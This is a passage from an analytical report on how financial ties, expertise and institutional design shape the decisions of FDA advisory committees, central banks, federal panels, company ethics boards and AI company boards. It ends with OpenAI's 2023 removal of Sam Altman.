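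In the split votes, members with any declared tie were 1.10 times as likely to support the drug as members without one (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). The link was strongest for ties to the drugmaker's competitors, at 1.20, although those members would seem to have had a reason to vote no. For ties to the drugmaker itself, the ratio was 0.74, but it came from only 11 meetings, and the interval of 0.39 to 1.39 is too wide to show whether those members were more or less likely to support the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened out more of the members with ties to the drugmaker. They also suggest that members with a tie to any drug company may simply be friendly to the industry, in which case the link would reflect a shared outlook rather than private gain.

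They then recounted the votes without the members who had ties. The result became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but no majority changed sides. This is only partly reassuring, because the recount doesn't remove any influence those members had on the others during the discussion.

The study did not include a 2005 meeting about painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors, which went differently. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% among members without conflicts. Without the votes of members who had taken fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. This is only one meeting, and people remember it because the split was so stark.

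*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined how members' financial conflicts related to their odds of voting for the company whose product was under review. It covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Consulting made up 34% of the conflicts and ownership 25%, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund (2016).

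| Member's ties | Odds of a favourable vote, compared with a member who has no ties | If an untied member's chance is 50%, the tied member's is |
|---|---|---|
| Only to the company under review | 1.49 times | 60% |
| To that company and to its competitors | 1.16 times (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| A seat on an advisory board, for that company only | 4.97 times | 83% |

The difference between 1.49 and 1.16 could be noise, so the result for advisory boards is the striking one. Kanter, as she now signs her work, later told a panel that an advisory role or an ownership stake raised the chance from 50% to 85%, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. She sensibly concluded that a tie is not a scandal in itself and that the type of tie matters a great deal.

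But companies choose their own advisers. A drugmaker will tend to invite scientists who already think well of its drug and might have voted for it without the fee. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought AI companies could do the same, by supporting people who already agree with them "rather than paying them to change their view". This selection effect is probably stronger among members of the public who speak at FDA meetings, since Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases where a company had flown the speaker in. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found that speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying favourably, but that the evidence for committee members was mixed.

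Kyle and Camara's *Experts and Financial Ties* found that members with financial ties published more and won more government research grants than other members. The paper used a statistical model of voting to separate skill from bias, and industry ties were associated with more of both. In the model, removing the ties would only slightly change how likely members are to vote for a drug.

### Central bankers and pollution scientists

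A central bank governor has much more power than a drug adviser. *How Do Central Bank Governors Matter?* (Mishra and Reshef, 2019) compares the CVs of central bank governors around the world from 1970 to 2011 with changes in financial regulation. Over an average term of 5.6 years, a governor who had worked in finance was associated with three times as much deregulation as one who had not. Wirsching's (2017) master's dissertation on 32 mostly rich countries also found that governors from the financial sector deregulated more.

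Mishra and Reshef got similar results for governors who had worked at the International Monetary Fund. The fund is a public institution that doesn't profit when banks face fewer rules, so this looks more like a shared outlook than private gain. Mishra and Reshef treat past jobs as signs of what governors prefer. But as in the studies of bank boards, selection could explain the link, since a government that already plans to deregulate may pick a banker to do it.

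More deregulation isn't necessarily bad policy either, and some of what governors learn in finance is useful. Mishra and Reshef attribute Paul Volcker's success against inflation in the 1980s partly to his credibility, which his experience in finance and at the Treasury had strengthened.

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists who received EPA research grants from the agency's advisory committees. He wanted to correct what he and others saw as a bias toward regulation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Rejects Trump Reforms of EPA Science Advisory Committees*. His concern is plausible, because a scientist who depends on an agency for money may hesitate to contradict it. But the agency put no comparable limit on industry representatives, as Gottlieb (2020) complains in *Big win in court!* on behalf of the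 doctors' group that led one of the lawsuits against the ban.

The ban also removed expertise. Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) explains that the grants are very competitive and often fund work on new environmental questions, so recipients become the specialists on those questions. If an advisory committee were formed on a newly discovered pollutant, most of the people who had studied it might be ineligible.

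A district court initially dismissed the doctors' case, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2019). In April 2020 a federal appeals court unanimously ruled for them. Judge David Tatel wrote that the directive did not address the possibility that it would exclude the very people EPA had judged good enough to fund, according to E&E News' *D.C. Circuit hands down ‘resounding win for science’*. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out* reports that a New York court struck down the policy the same month and barred the agency from using it to exclude grant recipients as a class.

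The courts did not decide whether grants bias scientists. The appeals court faulted EPA for failing to explain its change of policy. EPA did not appeal the New York ruling, and said that any future blanket ban would have to be a formal ethics regulation with the agreement of the Office of Government Ethics. A better-explained ban might therefore survive. The case still warns that an agency can choose a committee's opinions by treating only one side's ties as conflicts.

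### AI policy

AI has no equivalent of the FDA's voting records. Most researchers instead study regulatory capture, in which policy favors the regulated industry's interests over the public's. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked at American think tanks, universities and advocacy groups, but the group also included a few Europeans and one current and one former congressional staffer. Experts named agenda-setting, such as framing regulation as a threat to America's race with China, as an important channel of industry influence in 15 interviews. They named lobbying and other advocacy in 13, influence through academia in ten, and the status of technical experts and executives in seven.

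These counts show what informed people were worried about, which is useful because most influence happens in private, but they don't show how often each channel changed a policy. The interviewers gave everyone a table of possible channels and asked which mattered most, so the list may have shaped the answers. They chose interviewees partly through referrals and contacted nobody who was working for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time.

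Capture is also hard to establish in principle. Wei and colleagues define it as industry influence producing a policy that goes against the public interest. Their interviewees named 14 different public goals for AI regulation, so they would often disagree about whether a given policy went against the public interest. Most of them did not think American AI policy was captured at the time, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it was. Much has changed since early 2024, but the interviews can't show whether policy has moved toward capture or away from it.

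Most interviewees feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed using policy to affect competition, although critics often accuse big AI companies of wanting strict rules that would keep out smaller competitors.

The main later study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), has similar limits. It covers 100 news articles and labels 249 instances of 27 "capture mechanisms", from lobbying to hyping a technology. Ten of these instances were high-profile cases of people moving between government and industry. Six of the ten were in the US, and four of the ten involved an official who still owned a stake in a company while in office.

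Birhane and colleagues' figures depend heavily on which articles they read. Movement between government and industry came up in 24% of the 25 articles that researchers had shared with one another, but in only 5% of the 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search. Lobbying came up in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. Labelling was also difficult. Two people read each article independently, and in 35 of the 100 they did not agree on a single mechanism until they had discussed it. Birhane and colleagues describe their work as descriptive and do not claim to measure how much capture occurs. Their taxonomy is a good list of things to look for, but showing capture in a particular case also requires evidence that the policy would otherwise have been different.

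### Safety funders and advocacy groups

All four routes can also operate outside industry. A researcher whose salary comes from a foundation that worries about AI catastrophes may need it to renew her grant, has probably spent years among people who share its worries, and may suggest its other grantees as witnesses. For the same reasons, she may know more than anyone else on the panel about tests for dangerous capabilities. Her tie to the foundation could push her toward the 95% threshold, just as shares push a director toward 75%.

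A shareholder makes money if the launch goes well, whereas a foundation usually earns nothing from a delay, so a foundation probably influences members more through its outlook than through financial gain. A conflict rule based on shareholdings would miss nearly all of this influence and remove only the members who lean toward release, yet the panel would look neutral.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that advocacy groups bias AI policy toward imposing controls, because lawmakers start out knowing little about a new technology and adopt the groups' way of describing it. It thinks this also helps incumbent companies, which can then shape the details of the rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies might also try to capture a regulator, because AI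 might put them under economic pressure. Neither source measures these effects, but both are right that people who are independent of the AI companies can still have a stake in how AI is regulated.

In *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, Cooper and Golec found little significant evidence that FDA drug advisers voted in line with their financial interests. Members' level of expertise and associations with advocacy groups predicted votes better, sometimes for approval and sometimes against.

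The two kinds of tie can also overlap. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives to speak for the public, but some of them belong to groups that drug companies help to fund. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the agency has paid less attention to these members. An AI panel with a seat for "civil society" would also need to check whether the member's organization takes industry money.

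### Remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Other members learn whose claims to check, but the member who discloses a stake still has it. Lurie and colleagues found that after the FDA tightened its disclosure policy in 2002, members' declarations became much more detailed, while the rates of conflict and recusal hardly changed. The policy did not require declarations to name the competitor involved, and the share that named it fell from 54% to 1%. The public also needs to know how officials judge what members disclose. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the FDA still had not finalised guidance on this more than 13 years after a law required it.

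Recusal, or stepping out of a decision because of a conflict of interest, prevents a conflicted member from voting but also deprives the group of that member's knowledge. No cardiologist was present at a 2005 FDA committee meeting on whether a diabetes drug damaged the heart, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict. The agency can instead grant a waiver if it needs a member's expertise badly enough. GAO counted 15 recusals and one waiver across 17 meetings on opioids, which had an average of about 29 invited members each. A group can manage occasional absences like these, but a director with a large stake in the company would have to recuse herself from nearly every important decision.

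Divestment, or selling the stake, brings the director's threshold back from 75% to 90% and lets her stay on the board. Where possible, it is the best remedy for private gain, though it doesn't remove the influence of her outlook or old friendships. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and some candidates would rather refuse the seat than give up most of their wealth. At the time of Lurie's study, the FDA used a compromise. It automatically excluded members with more than $100,000 or 15% of their net worth in an affected company and used its judgment for smaller investments.

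Cooling-off periods make people wait between an industry job and a public role, or the reverse. In 2014, Public Citizen asked the FDA, in its *Letter to the FDA Concerning its Advisory Committee-Industry Revolving Door*, to stop current and former committee members from taking paid work to speak or consult for companies before the agency's committees. A wait after service doesn't deprive the panel of current knowledge, though it may put off some candidates. A wait before service is more of a problem, particularly in AI, where two years away from the laboratories could leave an expert out of date. The same two years might also weaken her loyalty to old colleagues, but nobody seems to have measured whether loyalty fades faster than expertise.

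Balancing a panel's membership is meant to offset members' ties instead of removing them, and American law requires federal advisory committees to be fairly balanced in their points of view. In the threshold example, suppose five members agree on q. Two shareholders have thresholds of 75%, a member with no stake has a threshold of 90%, and two cautious members have thresholds of 95%. A majority approves the release only if q passes 90%, so the neutral member decides. If a third shareholder replaces one of the cautious members, the group's threshold falls to 75%. Balance therefore depends on having a neutral member in the middle, and a panel split evenly between companies and their critics might not have one. Balance also won't help if one side has all the technical experts, because the others will struggle to challenge its estimate of q.

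### The shortage of experts without ties

Strict rules might exclude most of the people who understand frontier systems. Few organisations can afford to build these models, and academics who study them often depend on companies for computing power. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees compared the situation to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts worked outside the industry. Another recalled asking a group of researchers at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large percentage had.

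The FDA's experience partly supports the objection. Cooper and Golec report that average expertise on the FDA's advisory committees dropped sharply after an act of Congress effectively excluded members with financial conflicts. Votes for approval rose, presumably the opposite of what the reformers expected. Lurie and colleagues were more optimistic, because seven of the 16 committees they studied had kept their conflict rates at or below 20%. AI panels may find that harder, because there are far fewer people who have tested a frontier model than there are pharmacologists.

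How much bias a board should accept in return for expertise depends on the size of the stake. Consider another 100 proposed releases, of which 60 are each 95% likely to be safe, 20 are 80% likely and 20 are 40% likely. An expert can tell the three groups apart. A non-expert sees only the average, 81%, and rejects every release because that is below 90%. The expected results below use the public's original values of 1 for each safe release and −9 for each unsafe one.

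| Who decides | Releases approved | Net result for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert with no stake | 0 | 0 |
| Expert with no stake | 60 | +30 |
| Expert whose stake raises her B to 3 | 80 | +10 |
| Expert whose stake raises her B to 14 | 100 | −90 |

The expert with a modest stake still does better than the cautious non-expert, but the expert with a huge stake approves everything and does far more harm than the non-expert would. So the objection is a good argument against banning every tie, but not for seating people with fortunes in the companies they judge. For PCAST's members, the size of their holdings matters more than the fact that they have them.

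Past employment and small or spread-out investments therefore seem acceptable for a voting member if she discloses them. A current advisory role or a large holding in the company under review does not seem acceptable. The FDA's advisory-board figures are the best evidence for this distinction, even allowing for selection effects. Exceptions should be rare, and whoever grants one should publish the reason.

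People whose ties bar them from voting can still explain the tests and answer questions as witnesses. Industry representatives on FDA committees traditionally did this, although in April 2025 the agency said it would remove them where the law allowed. Witnesses with ties will often favour the company, as the FDA's public speakers did, so the voting members have to know enough to cross-examine them. For government, Wei and colleagues recommend building up technical staff and independent sources of research funding. That would take years, but it is the only one of these measures that increases the number of experts without ties.

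## How corporate boards and government panels differ

The machine-learning researcher would judge the ambiguous model the same way on the company's board as on a government panel. Her board vote could stop the release, but as a panel member she could only help write advice that officials are free to ignore. Some companies also appoint an ethics council, which usually has neither a board's power nor a public panel's openness. The table shows how the three bodies usually work in the United States.

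| | Company board | Federal advisory panel | Company ethics council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | Shareholders, or at some AI companies a nonprofit or trust | The president, an agency head or sometimes Congress | Management |
| Who can remove them | Usually whoever holds most of the votes | Usually the official who appointed them | Management, unless a charter or contract prevents it |
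| Duty owed | Care and loyalty to the company | Federal ethics rules for most members | Whatever the charter or contract sets |
| Power over a release | Can stop it | None | Usually none |
| Confidential information | A broad legal right to see company records | Whatever agencies and companies share | Whatever the company shares |
| Time | Part-time, with no end date for the board itself | Part-time, and the charter normally lapses after two years | Part-time, for as long as the company wants |
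| Disclosure | Listed companies name their directors, but discussions stay private | Meetings and papers are mostly public | Up to the company |
| Who can overrule them | A majority shareholder, by replacing them, and occasionally a court | The official who receives the advice | Management |

Corporate boards have the most power over whether a model is released, but they are the hardest to observe because they deliberate in private. Federal advisory panels usually meet in public, so they leave the best records of how experts argued, even though their advice is not binding.

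### Directors' duties in Delaware

Delaware law governs OpenAI's operating company, Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet. SpaceX is a Texas company, but its directors have similar basic duties. A director's duty to act carefully mostly means informing herself properly before she decides. Courts rarely punish directors just because a decision turned out badly. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest.

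The five directors would probably be safe from a shareholder lawsuit if they spent an afternoon on the two test scores and then launched the model, even if criminals later used it to shut down a hospital. They would probably be just as safe if they delayed the launch for two months and lost a big customer. Because the law leaves directors such a wide choice, it matters a lot who they are.

The public benefit corporation widens that choice but adds little enforcement. The business judgment rule also covers how its directors balance profit against the company's mission. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the mission, so the hospital could not. They must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In a private company worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion. The Harvard chapter reports that some scholars consider the form nearly redundant, because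 directors of ordinary companies already have most of this protection when they consider other people's interests. Still, the form gives a cautious director a good answer when an investor complains that a delay is illegal.

Delaware's company statute also fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees, board committees or outside advisers. She must reasonably believe that the subject is within their competence, and the company must have chosen them with reasonable care. The former bank regulator could therefore read the 45% score, trust the head of research and vote to launch without knowing that ten attempts at each break-in would have given a higher score.

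The researcher has less protection. If she reads the appendix and realises the 45% is unreliable, she can hardly claim to have relied on it in good faith. In a 2004 case about the buyout of the telecoms company Emerging Communications, a Delaware court found a director liable for approving an unfair price, partly because he specialised in the sector's finances and should have recognised that the price was unfair. Several colleagues without his background had relied on the financial adviser and escaped liability. The rule seems fair, but it gives cautious experts a reason to turn down board seats and managers a reason to prefer directors who won't notice problems.

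Even generalist directors can rely on others only up to a point. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, liable for approving its sale after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, without asking for any written analysis. Delaware then let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, so the same conduct would now cost directors less.

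Directors must also make a good-faith effort to find out about serious problems. In 2019 the same court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety. By analogy, a frontier AI board would be taking a legal risk if it never asked for safety tests, but probably not if it received a weak test report every quarter and trusted it. The law therefore gives boards much more reason to set up a reporting system than to appoint someone who can tell whether the reports are any good.

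### Founders who control the votes

Shareholders normally elect the directors, but at several large AI developers the founders have more votes than everyone else combined. According to Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company had about 2.2 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 342 million Class B shares with ten votes each in April. The Class B shares therefore make up 13.5% of the total but have 61% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, owns nearly all the Class B shares, according to the investor network PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

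Mark Zuckerberg controls 61% of the votes at Meta, so even if every other shareholder wanted to replace the board with AI safety researchers, he could block them. They can't easily change the voting rules either. NorthStar Asset Management (2026) asked shareholders to support a plan for one vote per share at the annual meeting in May, but Zuckerberg could block that too, because the proposal needed a majority under the existing rules.

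Alphabet, which owns Google, also has one class of shares with ten votes each and another with none. Its annual reports up to early 2025 show that its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held slightly more than half of the votes. Neither had a majority alone, so if they disagreed, other shareholders could decide the outcome.

Elon Musk has tighter control of SpaceX. The company now includes his AI developer xAI, which had already merged with the social network X, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). When SpaceX filed to list its shares in May 2026, Musk held 12.3% of the ordinary Class A shares and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which again have ten votes each. This gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). A letter from investment-fund overseers, described by Fortune (2026), puts the figure at 79%, but the difference doesn't matter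 in practice.

Under SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of that filing, Class B shareholders elect a majority of the directors, and both classes vote together on the rest. Musk therefore controls every seat. Only a vote of Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, so, as the fund overseers pointed out, he can lose his job only by voting against himself. Gujarat Samachar's *SpaceX IPO filing says only Elon Musk can remove Elon Musk* cites governance experts who noted that a board usually keeps the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, even when a founder has most of the votes. Meta's directors could in theory dismiss Zuckerberg, although he could then replace them, whereas SpaceX's directors can't dismiss Musk at all.

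Changing the directors would still make some difference at these companies. Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole, so a founder can't lawfully order them to approve a release. They can demand the second team's results and vote no. If the founder wants to remove them, he has to do so openly. If a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about how it operates, the company has to report the disagreement within four business days. An AI safety expert with a strong public reputation may therefore have more influence by threatening to resign than by voting.

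Founder control can also help a cautious board. If Zuckerberg agreed with his directors that a model was too dangerous to sell, impatient investors could not overrule them. But founder control makes it much harder to attribute decisions to who sits on the board at Meta or SpaceX than at a company with dispersed shareholders, because anyone who says the board's experts caused a delay also has to explain why the founder allowed it.

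### Federal advisory panels

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups that give American officials collective advice and include at least one person from outside the government. PCAST is one of them. Each committee needs a written charter and a federal employee who approves its meetings and agendas, attends the meetings, and can end them.

The act's fair-balance requirement covers the committee's functions as well as its members' points of view. It sets no quota for technical experts and lets the appointing official decide which points of view count. On a panel about frontier models, the official could balance companies against their critics or large developers against small ones, and the two approaches could produce very different panels. The official could also satisfy a plausible reading of the rule without appointing anyone who has ever tested a model, although critics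 could argue that the committee's functions require that experience.

Courts have struggled to enforce the balance rule. In 1989 a consumer group challenged a food-safety committee that had no consumer advocates. The challenge failed on appeal, where the three judges wrote separate opinions and one held that courts could not decide such questions at all. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that a commission on policing had broken the act, in part because all of its members came from law enforcement, but he let it publish its report with a disclaimer about the violation. An official who ignores the rule may therefore face more embarrassment than obstruction of the panel's work.

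The openness rules for government panels are stricter. The agency must announce meetings ahead of time, normally by at least 15 days, let the public attend and submit statements, and make the committee's papers available. But it can close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, which might include the most interesting test results for a frontier model. Subcommittees can usually work in private, provided the full committee properly debates their work.

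A group made up entirely of government employees is exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, even if it consults outsiders. Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force met many industry representatives in 2001, and critics claimed that some had in effect become members. A federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto. The Super Intelligence Force, the group of senior officials described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), would probably be exempt too if only officials vote. An accurate membership list can therefore omit outsiders who did most of the talking.

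Officials can also reject a panel's advice. If a presidential committee publishes a report, the president or his delegate must tell Congress within a year either what he plans to do about it or why he plans to do nothing. The FDA provides an example from outside AI. In November 2020, it consulted outside advisers with plenty of relevant expertise about aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, and none of them voted to accept a key trial as the main evidence that it worked. The agency approved the drug the following June on the basis of a different measure, and three of the advisers resigned.

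A government advisory panel can be easy to get rid of. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships on its advisory committees at once, including those on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. Officials may have to keep a committee that Congress created, but they can often replace its members or leave seats empty.

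Published advice still has some force, because an official who rejects it may have to defend the decision to reporters, Congress and occasionally a judge. It has the most force when the advisers agree and can explain their reasons in public. A technical expert on a panel probably has more influence by writing a clear argument that opponents of the policy can use than by winning a close vote.

### Company ethics councils

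In March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), a group of eight outsiders who would discuss the ethics of its AI work. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against her appointment because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration, and another member resigned. Google shut the council down about a week after announcing it, before the members' knowledge of AI could be tested. The choice of members clearly mattered, but the dispute was about values and public legitimacy.

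In 2019 the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier report in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) that Axon had not consulted the board first and that nine of the 11 members resigned.

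Axon paused the project within days. The resignations probably added to the pressure, but it's hard to tell how much, because the plan had also caused a public outcry. The members had the relevant knowledge and had used it to reach a clear conclusion, but they had no right to be consulted. Their best remaining option was to resign, which they could do only once because it destroyed the board.

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices:

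- its responsibilities
- its legal structure
- its membership
- how it makes decisions, and whether they bind the company
- its resources

ATEAC failed over its membership, while Axon's board failed because its decisions weren't binding. More resources would not have saved either of them.

An ethics board's responsibilities can vary a great deal. It could advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, help with risk assessments, review the company's overall risk management, or interpret its ethical principles. It could also receive complaints from whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw and whose research lead threatens to fire him if he speaks up. The board could take his complaint straight to the directors.

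Schuett and colleagues consider a model's release one of the most important points to intervene. They also warn that if an ethics board adds another layer of review, the company's own teams might test less thoroughly because they expect the board to catch their mistakes. A part-time board that can only do a quick check would not make up for that loss. Reviewing a company's risk management also takes very specific expertise, which Schuett and colleagues expect most board members to lack.

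An ethics board can be part of the company or a separate organisation, such as a nonprofit, that works for it under contract. Separation makes it harder for managers to pressure the members, but it may also limit the members' access to confidential test results. Schuett and colleagues describe the design options but don't claim to have tested which works best. They report that an internal review committee at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

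Meta's Oversight Board comes closest to having real power, since its rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts bind the company. Two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos, argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026) that AI companies need a similar overseer, one that makes binding decisions, chooses its own members, and publishes its reasoning. They also say the company shouldn't be able to cut the overseer's funding in retaliation or change its standards whenever they become inconvenient. Yoshino and Lemos naturally think well of their own institution, and restoring one post costs a company far less than withholding a model worth billions. Still, their conditions would fix most of what went wrong at Axon. An overseer that met all of them would be closer to a second board of directors than to an advisory council.

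### The amoral drift argument

Even a binding structure may not last if it costs the company too much money. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called the tendency of listed companies to give up their social commitments over time "amoral drift." In their argument, this can happen even if shareholders aren't selfish. Suppose a bidder plans to buy an AI company and scrap its safety tests, and offers $10 a share more than the market price. A woman with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. If she alone decided whether the bid succeeded, she would feel so responsible that she would refuse even $5,000. But if her shares have only a one in 10,000 chance of deciding it, that feeling, weighted by the chance, offsets only 50 cents of her gain, so she sells. If everyone reasons this way, the bid succeeds even though all of them would have preferred it to fail. Directors who expect such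 a bid may scrap the tests themselves to keep control.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by limiting what shareholders could do to their boards. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the greater threat came from employees and the large technology companies that supply computing power, to whom both companies had given valuable stakes. These "superstakeholders" (the chapter's term) profit from risky growth just as shareholders do, but they can also cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI's valuation in sales of employees' shares rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year. When its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he returned within days.

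If the argument is right, adding technical experts to a board won't help much. A researcher on the board may convince her four colleagues that a model is dangerous, but the board still can't hold it back for long if the engineers and the cloud supplier refuse to accept the decision.

The chapter considers two ways to change the incentives. A company could give employees more shares if it meets safety goals. But someone would have to measure safety fairly, and such awards typically pay out after about three years, perhaps long before the harm appears. Or the company could raise money through special loans, such as bonds it needn't repay if it keeps to its mission, and pay employees and suppliers in cash. A company that needs tens of billions of dollars would have difficulty finding enough investors willing to lend on those terms.

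Commercial pressure does not always destroy unusual governance structures. The strongest counterexamples are companies that foundations have controlled for decades, such as Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg in Denmark. The Harvard chapter itself cites research finding that such companies tend to be fairly profitable and that foundation ownership may help them resist short-term pressure and keep to a mission. They seem to do best when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the managers but still feel like owners.

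Employees can also push in the other direction. Google's staff helped end ATEAC over a question of values. Schuett and colleagues mention reports that key employees left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they disagreed with OpenAI's commercial strategy. Even in November 2023, OpenAI's employees may have been defending a leader they trusted as well as the value of their shares. The chapter presents its account of their motives as speculative, and it relies heavily on this one episode.

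The reply shows that drift isn't inevitable, but it is less reassuring for AI developers than for brewers. An established brewer can fund most of its investment from profits, whereas frontier developers have depended on outsiders for money and computing power. The risk of drift should therefore be highest when a company is about to raise money or renegotiate a large computing contract. A company's legal form also affects which pressures it faces. Anthropic's stock-market listing exposed it to pressure from ordinary shareholders, although the founders' narrow majority of general votes should block the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales had in mind.

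### The board committee in the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, sets out four layers of control. The first three are internal safety controls, an internal team that checks them, and an independent external auditor or evaluator. The fourth is an independent board committee, which each company commits to designate. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, the committee will oversee the internal and external auditors and the teams that run the controls, receive their reports, and make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

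The direct reporting line could be valuable because a committee that hears from the testers and the outside auditor separately would be more likely to learn why the second team's result was in an appendix.

But the accord does not appear to require anyone on the committee to understand what they hear. The Tribune and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) together quote most of the one-page document, and none of the quoted wording mentions members' expertise, defines "independent" or gives the committee an explicit right to stop a release. The rules for company accounts are much more specific. Nasdaq, for example, requires every member of a listed company's audit committee to be able to read financial statements. A similar rule for AI might require every member to be able to follow an evaluation report, and at least one to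 have run evaluations.

The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties and puts no agency in charge of checking compliance. The accord also sets no technical standards for the audits. According to Crowell & Moring, Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would address some of the same issues, including corporate governance. Until that bill or a similar one passes, each company can decide what counts as a suitable committee.

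SpaceX will be the hardest test of the accord, which Musk signed for xAI. Because Musk has most of the votes, stock-exchange rules exempt the company from having a majority of independent directors, though it still needs an independent audit committee. He could fill a safety committee with AI experts who have no financial ties to him and still remove them after their first disagreement.

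## OpenAI's board and its safety committee, 2023 to 2026

Nobody at OpenAI has enough votes to dismiss its directors the way Musk can at SpaceX. That left the board free to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving. OpenAI has since appointed lawyers, financiers, a retired general and two machine-learning researchers to its board, and has given a committee of directors the power to stop a release. Establishing whether the new members changed any decisions is much harder than identifying them.

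### Four votes against Altman

In autumn 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company. Three of the nonprofit's six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the only machine-learning researcher among the six. The other three were outsiders who held no shares in OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Helen Toner studied AI policy at Georgetown University and had worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the research on AI safety. Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur who also had ties to AI safety organisations.

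On 17 November Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman as chair. The main reason they gave publicly was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". A popular explanation at the time was that board members who feared AI and had no financial stake in OpenAI had removed Altman for selling the technology too fast.

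The part about money holds up fairly well. According to OpenAI's employees, the directors told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", which a venture capitalist would be unlikely to say. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023, including Reid Hoffman, an investor who also sat on the board of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. The four votes to remove Altman were a majority only because the board had shrunk from nine members to six. Sutskever later testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with him. His testimony is unusually direct evidence that the board's membership mattered, although he was recalling events from two years earlier. He also had a financial interest in OpenAI, so distance from investors can't explain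 his own vote.

The evidence that safety views led to Altman's removal is weaker. D'Angelo also voted to remove him, though he had no comparable ties to safety organisations. Emmett Shear, whom the directors briefly made interim chief executive, wrote that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. However, the new board published only a summary and had an interest in closing the matter.

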